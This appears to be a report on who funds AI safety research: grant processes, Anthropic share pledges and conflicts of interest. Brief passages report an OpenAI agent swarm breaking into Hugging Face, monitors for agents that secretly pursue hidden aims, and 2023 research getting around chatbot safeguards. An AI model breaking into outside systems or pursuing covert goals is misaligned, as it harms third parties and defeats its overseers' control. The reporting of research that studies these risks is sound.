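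A newer arrangement raises the same problem. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund's operations, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Four of the nine agreed to be named. Three of these, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were recommended for between about $0.5m and $1m in that year's Main Round, including matching pledges. The fourth is a Berkeley research centre where Critch has a part-time post.

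Such groups are worth asking because they know the field and may see how a grant could backfire, but they may also be commenting on their competitors. The panel's opinions do not bind the company. The company keeps each organisation's answers confidential so that the organisations can speak freely. Early messages to Recommenders had wrongly described the panel as able to veto grants, and the company's chief executive took responsibility for the error.

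Habryka thinks the people who run the fund have become too cautious. In the interview with Chen, Habryka said they had suddenly blocked Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations in 2026, after about 25 had been told to expect money, and guessed that this delayed between $3m and $10m in funding. This decision and the fund's cancellation of a grant in October show that the operators can overrule the people they recruited to choose grants. Habryka is not a neutral critic, having since started Lightcone Commons, which uses the same S-process but aims for simpler applications and four rounds a year.

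### The 2026 rounds

The 2026 Main Round again had Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The fund estimated that it would distribute $14m to $28m, but the final figure was $63.64m, largely because Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor. The two donors divided their money differently. Tallinn accounts for $2.7m of the recommendation for Oath Technologies and Moskovitz for $243,000. Moskovitz's largest contribution was $3.0m to Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, which also received up to $671,000 from Tallinn. The recommendation of up to $2.2m for METR came from Tallinn alone.

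Some of the awards fit Tallinn's wish to restrict AI. PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, received about $1.5m, two-thirds of it from Tallinn. Other awards went to hardware security, AI evaluation and research on extending human life.

The fund also planned three theme rounds, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2m to $4m each and their own specialist Recommenders. It expected to announce the results by the end of November 2026 but had published none by mid-November. These rounds are open to work unrelated to AI, so they may reduce AI's share of the fund's giving.

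### Whether temporary evaluators are enough

In May 2026, the S-process came up in the debate over Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers. The former Recommender who asked why good organisations still lacked money pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two who move millions of dollars using common sense. The commenter argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard for short-term hires, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

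Coefficient Giving answered that it already supported many of the fund's grantees generously. In other cases it had private information that made it less optimistic, and it wondered whether Recommenders with more time and context would have made the same grants. It also said that most of the new staff time would go to strategy and active grantmaking, whereas Recommenders mostly respond to applications.

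The two sides disagreed less about experience than it first seemed. A colleague had earlier suggested that grantmakers needed about six years of work experience, but Coefficient Giving now said that its generalist jobs often suited recent graduates. Part of its difficulty was that it could hire only so many beginners before it needed more managers.

The reply weakens the commenter's dilemma, because temporary evaluators could be good at choosing among existing organisations but unable to start new ones. But it does not explain why Coefficient Giving couldn't hire them for the easier task of choosing, which would free its permanent staff for active grantmaking. The twelve Recommenders of 2025 directed an average of about $2.9m each. If that took them one or two months, they moved money about as fast as Coefficient Giving expects of a new grantmaker.

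The speed of the grants is weak evidence of their quality, and the fund collects little other evidence of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) does not generally track what grantees do with their money, and it gives rejected applicants no feedback. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, says it has learned from following the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015, partly through information that grantees share only with funders.

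Habryka doubts that this experience helps as much as Coefficient Giving thinks. Habryka believes that people who only make grants lose touch with the work they are judging, and that Coefficient Giving did better when its staff also researched and published their own ideas. Temporary Recommenders avoid that problem because they return to their usual jobs after a round, but this creates the conflicts of interest described above. Moskovitz now funds both approaches, so people outside Coefficient Giving make some of the choices.

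### Schmidt Sciences and academic research

Schmidt Sciences works in a more traditional way. In February 2025 it announced the first grants of its AI Safety Science programme, giving $10m to 27 projects, or about $370,000 each. The programme focused narrowly on technical methods for testing and evaluating large language models. The foundation argued in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) that existing safety benchmarks were too limited and that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute.

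It therefore arranged for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, to supply computing power and for OpenAI to give access to its models through an API, as well as offering money. An API lets a researcher's software send a model questions and collect the answers. That is enough for many tests of behaviour, but it does not normally let anyone examine a model's internal workings.

Bo Li, a Schmidt Sciences grantee and computer scientist at the University of Illinois, is building a virtual environment for automatically attacking and testing AI agents, partly to find out what access different kinds of evaluation require. Her colleague Daniel Kang is measuring how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, according to *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025).

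The grantees' views differ widely. Yoshua Bengio has warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, while Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, is known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Another grantee, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Kolter's project investigates why an attack developed for one model often works on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. In 2023 Kolter's research showed how to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The board seat gives Kolter an interest in OpenAI, whose models the programme uses, though Schmidt Sciences provides the money.

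In 2026 Schmidt Sciences issued another call, Science of Trustworthy AI. Manifund found no published total for the call, so the $20m in its table for that year is an estimate. AI safety is only part of the foundation's AI work. Manifund describes the rest as more concerned with beneficial uses and with making AI more capable. Schmidt Sciences has also backed the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both gave to the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

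The 2025 programme fits under risk assessment in the Singapore Consensus. People who disagree about the size of AI's dangers can still agree that better tests would be useful, which may be why the programme could fund both Bengio and Narayanan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants more often fall outside the Consensus because many pay for policy work and advocacy.

But Schmidt Sciences chose the projects two months before the Singapore meeting, and it had already settled on testing by then. Academics received the grants but may not have decided who got them, since the foundation did not say in its announcement who judged the proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of its twelve Recommenders that year and published what each track had contributed to every grant. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how Tallinn's money was divided than about how Schmidt Sciences picked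 its 27 projects, even though those projects look more like the scientists' shared agenda.

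## AI companies as funders: the AI Safety Fund and donations of company shares

AI companies fund outside safety research mainly by contributing to shared research funds, and their founders, employees and investors do so mainly by giving away shares or the proceeds from selling them. Shares could become by far the larger source. The companies' joint fund has raised a little over $10m since 2023, while Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged shares that were worth $112bn when the company went public in November 2026.

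### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, helped start the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations also contributed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first.

In its first round, in 2024, the fund invited particular researchers to develop better tests of what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. It would pay only for research on models already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This kept the work close to real products but left out models still in development and most theory.

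Two of the resulting tests deal with biological weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, to test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on the steps towards a bacterial attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (2025) also describes a laboratory study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Some beginners attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure with the help of an AI model, and others attempt it with only the internet. If the first group succeeds more often, the model has given them practical help that they could not easily find elsewhere. An independent board of biosafety and security experts reviews the results, and its review determines whether and when the Forum publishes them.

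In late 2024 the fund called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, and received more than 100. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grantees, who shared more than $5m, or roughly $450,000 each on average. None of the project titles mentions synthetic content. Going by the titles, seven projects measure or test what AI systems can do. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Three more build ways to detect threats or oversee AI systems, including Apollo Research's monitors for agents that secretly pursue their own aims. The University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents might use sanctions to control each other's behaviour.

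The Forum took over the fund between the calls and the announcement, after Meridian said in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum described the selection as rigorous but did not name the reviewers in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the selection Meridian had done before it left.

The change removes a formal safeguard. Under Meridian, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade an outside organisation to reject it. Now the companies' own industry body manages grants for research on their models. Meridian was not fully independent, since the companies supplied much of the money and could decline to supply more, but having an outside manager made it harder for them to interfere with a single grant. By contrast, when OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, a British government body kept control of grant selection.

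The Forum plans to spend the rest of the AI Safety Fund on narrowly scoped projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. Probably less than $5m is left, because the December round alone used about half of the fund. The Forum will have to decide what counts as a bottleneck before anyone can apply or be invited, which gives it more say over the topics than a broad open call would.

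The AI Safety Fund is too small to steer the whole field. Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times as much in August 2026 alone. Anthropic has given $20m to a political group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, about twice what the four companies and their philanthropic partners had together put into the fund.

### Pledges of company shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). It was also likely to make funders more dependent on the share price of AI companies, known as equity exposure, because much of the money that AI safety groups now hope for is in Anthropic shares.

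In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. These additions would make the fund's stake grow faster in value than the company. After a 50% rise from the baseline and one addition, for example, the fund would hold 7% of the company, and its stake would be worth 2.1 times as much as at the baseline.

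The co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The founders could give away most of their wealth and lose little control over the company because, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company they own holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to any profits. A separate trust, which is meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

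Employees have also pledged shares. Anthropic matched early hires' donations three to one and says about half of its employees take part in donation matching (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Matching has a cost for other shareholders, and Anthropic reported a non-cash expense for it in figures it showed to prospective investors (Weinberg, *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*).

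Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, reported that TechCrunch, a technology news site, put the employees' pledges at $23bn and the company's matches at $53bn. That is an average match of about 2.3 to one, so later hires probably got less generous terms than the first ones.

The largest comparable holding belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and can appoint its board. The table compares its stake with the promises from Anthropic.

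| Holder | Shares | Approximate value | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their holdings | $112bn at the listing price | They can withdraw the pledge |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | $80bn at $95 a share | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Anthropic's employees | Pledged shares | $23bn | Many cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
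| Anthropic, matching employees' gifts | Matching shares | $53bn | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130bn | OpenAI had not gone public by late November 2026 |

TechCrunch's total of $156bn covers the public benefit fund, the employees and the matches. It cannot include the founders' full pledge, which is almost five times TechCrunch's figure for employees.

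### How much could reach safety research

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has said that the new AI fortunes could add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy. His projection is based on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370bn in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his figure assumes both companies list and donors spend 10% of these assets each year. Only Anthropic had listed by late November 2026.

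The $40bn would be spread across all causes, from malaria to farm animals, but even a small part of it would greatly increase AI safety funding. If donors gave 5% to AI safety, the field would receive $2bn a year, more than all the funders in Manifund's table together expected to give in 2026. If they gave 1%, the field would receive $400m a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

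Nobody knows what share of the donations will go to AI safety. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much it might receive, because the donors at Anthropic are individuals who will decide for themselves. Many employees are interested in effective altruism, which makes gifts to AI safety more likely, but the movement also supports global health and animal welfare.

The public benefit fund may do less for outside safety research than its size suggests. Anthropic plans to keep most of its own safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It suggested the fund might make large donations to established non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people, citing the effects of AI on workers as an example. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

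The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of its three initial programmes, alongside others on disease and civil society. It describes AI resilience as practical technical solutions for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. In June 2026 it was finalising $130m in resilience grants, a large sum for this field but only about 0.1% of the value of its stake in OpenAI.

### Funders who invested in Anthropic

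Some of the field's established donors invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first big investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. The people behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences therefore helped finance a company whose models their grantees study. The size of their remaining stakes matters more today than the size of their original investments. However, American listing documents generally have to identify only directors, top executives and owners of more than 5%, so smaller holdings can stay private.

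Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. An investor can argue that someone else would have bought the shares anyway and spent the profit on something less useful. But an investment also gives the company respectability, and it may make the investor slower to criticise it in public.

Tallinn's grants don't seem intended to protect Anthropic's share price, because they include money for PauseAI Global and MIRI, which both want to stop the most advanced AI development.

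### Do companies shape the agenda?

Critics still expect donors with AI shares to favour research that suits the companies. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quoted a commenter who predicted that these donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them." Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which ties the publication to these donors.

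The AI Safety Fund's projects give some support to the charge. The 11 projects of December 2025 include several tests that companies could use on their own models, and none of the titles suggests a study of company behaviour, such as whether companies keep their safety promises. But Schmidt Sciences also chose testing for its first programme, and the scientists who met in Singapore made risk assessment one of their three areas. The fund's choices resemble those of people outside the companies, so the topics alone cannot show that the companies distorted the fund's priorities.

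The rejected applications would be better evidence. The charge would be much more convincing if the fund had turned down strong proposals on company conduct and accepted weaker ones on testing. It would also help to know whether researchers change their subjects or soften their conclusions after taking company money. A list of grants isn't enough to settle either question, because it leaves out the work that nobody proposed.

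The risk of bias is clearest for organisations that check the companies' claims. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers. A non-profit with no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from employees who own them.

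Potential grantees handle this problem in different ways. The testing organisation METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published conflict-of-interest policies on gifts from company employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI. Without such a policy, it is harder for outsiders to know which gifts an organisation would refuse, though the lack of one does not show that the organisation would give in to pressure.

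Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher quoted by Transformer, sees a risk whenever people pay others to hold them accountable, but expects Anthropic's employees to mostly honour their pledges. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, more harshly portrays effective altruists as people who think they know better than everyone else where their riches should go. This criticism mostly concerns the donors' attitude rather than whether their money would bias research. Transformer's more specific concern is groupthink. Many researchers who monitor Anthropic already share its employees' worldview, and billions of dollars from those employees would strengthen it even if no donor asked for anything in return.

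### Redwood Research and OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Redwood Research was one of the two main outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and had granted it $36m the previous November, according to Smith. Redwood's researchers had done much of the early work on control evaluations, which Open Philanthropy marked with a star in its 2025 call for proposals.

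The case is good evidence that private donors can build expertise before a company or government needs it. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, but Berger said these have struggled to keep staff. Berger also argued that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies "regulating themselves."

It is weaker evidence of independence, because OpenAI chose whom to bring in and an investigator who needs a company's records depends on its cooperation. Coefficient Giving's funding meant Redwood did not rely on OpenAI for its survival, which should have made it easier to report unwelcome findings. Moskovitz had also invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which might lead a suspicious reader to expect Redwood to be too hard on OpenAI, but a funder's investment is not evidence that a grantee changed its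 conclusions.

Stan (2026) used the case in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* to argue that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. This applies more to the money the field expects than to the money that paid for Redwood. Coefficient Giving still gets most of its funds from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook.

### People who move between funders and companies

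People, as well as shares, link the companies to their critics. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and later joined Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. He had helped build the largest funder of outside safety research before he led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 after almost seven years. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the new job as helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith had led a team that investigated the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, including beliefs about how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

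Coefficient Giving has also lost staff to the OpenAI Foundation, which hired Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on using AI against disease. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board. Coefficient Giving is therefore not tied only to Anthropic, though Smith called it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

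These moves can spread useful knowledge. A former grantmaker may persuade a company to take a risk more seriously, and a foundation needs board members who understand alignment. But whether or not their funder owns AI shares, grantmakers who might later want a job at a company have a reason to avoid angering it, and those who stay may find it awkward to fund criticism of their former colleagues.

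### What a fall in share prices would do

The value of a pledge of shares can change quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading before falling 13% on the second, according to Faisal. That fall cut the value of the 847 million shares promised to the public benefit fund by about $10.7bn, roughly ten times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. The shares still ended the second day slightly above the $83 sale price.

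Both the loss and the earlier gains were only on paper. Transformer put the founders' pledge at about $38bn in early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380bn. By the listing, the pledge was worth almost three times as much, although the founders had not added to it. An organisation that hires staff based on such a figure could be in trouble if the shares fall before the donors sell.

The effect on annual giving depends on whether donors keep their shares. If they do, and give away 10% of the shares' value each year as Berger's projection assumes, halving the share price also halves the grants. Donors who sell early and reinvest the money elsewhere can keep giving, but many of Anthropic's employees will not have this choice until spring 2027. A fall in the market does not affect money a grantee has already received, but it may affect later payments of a multi-year grant.

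The field has suddenly lost a large donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund promised grants from his cryptocurrency fortune, and some groups had to return money after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that donations from lawfully earned Anthropic shares would not be subject to such clawbacks even if the AI industry failed.

The harm done by a fall in the share price also depends on its cause. If investors lose confidence because AI progress has stalled, some safety research may become less urgent, and a smaller budget would do less harm. A serious AI accident could also bring the shares down, leaving outside researchers with less money when companies and governments most needed their help.
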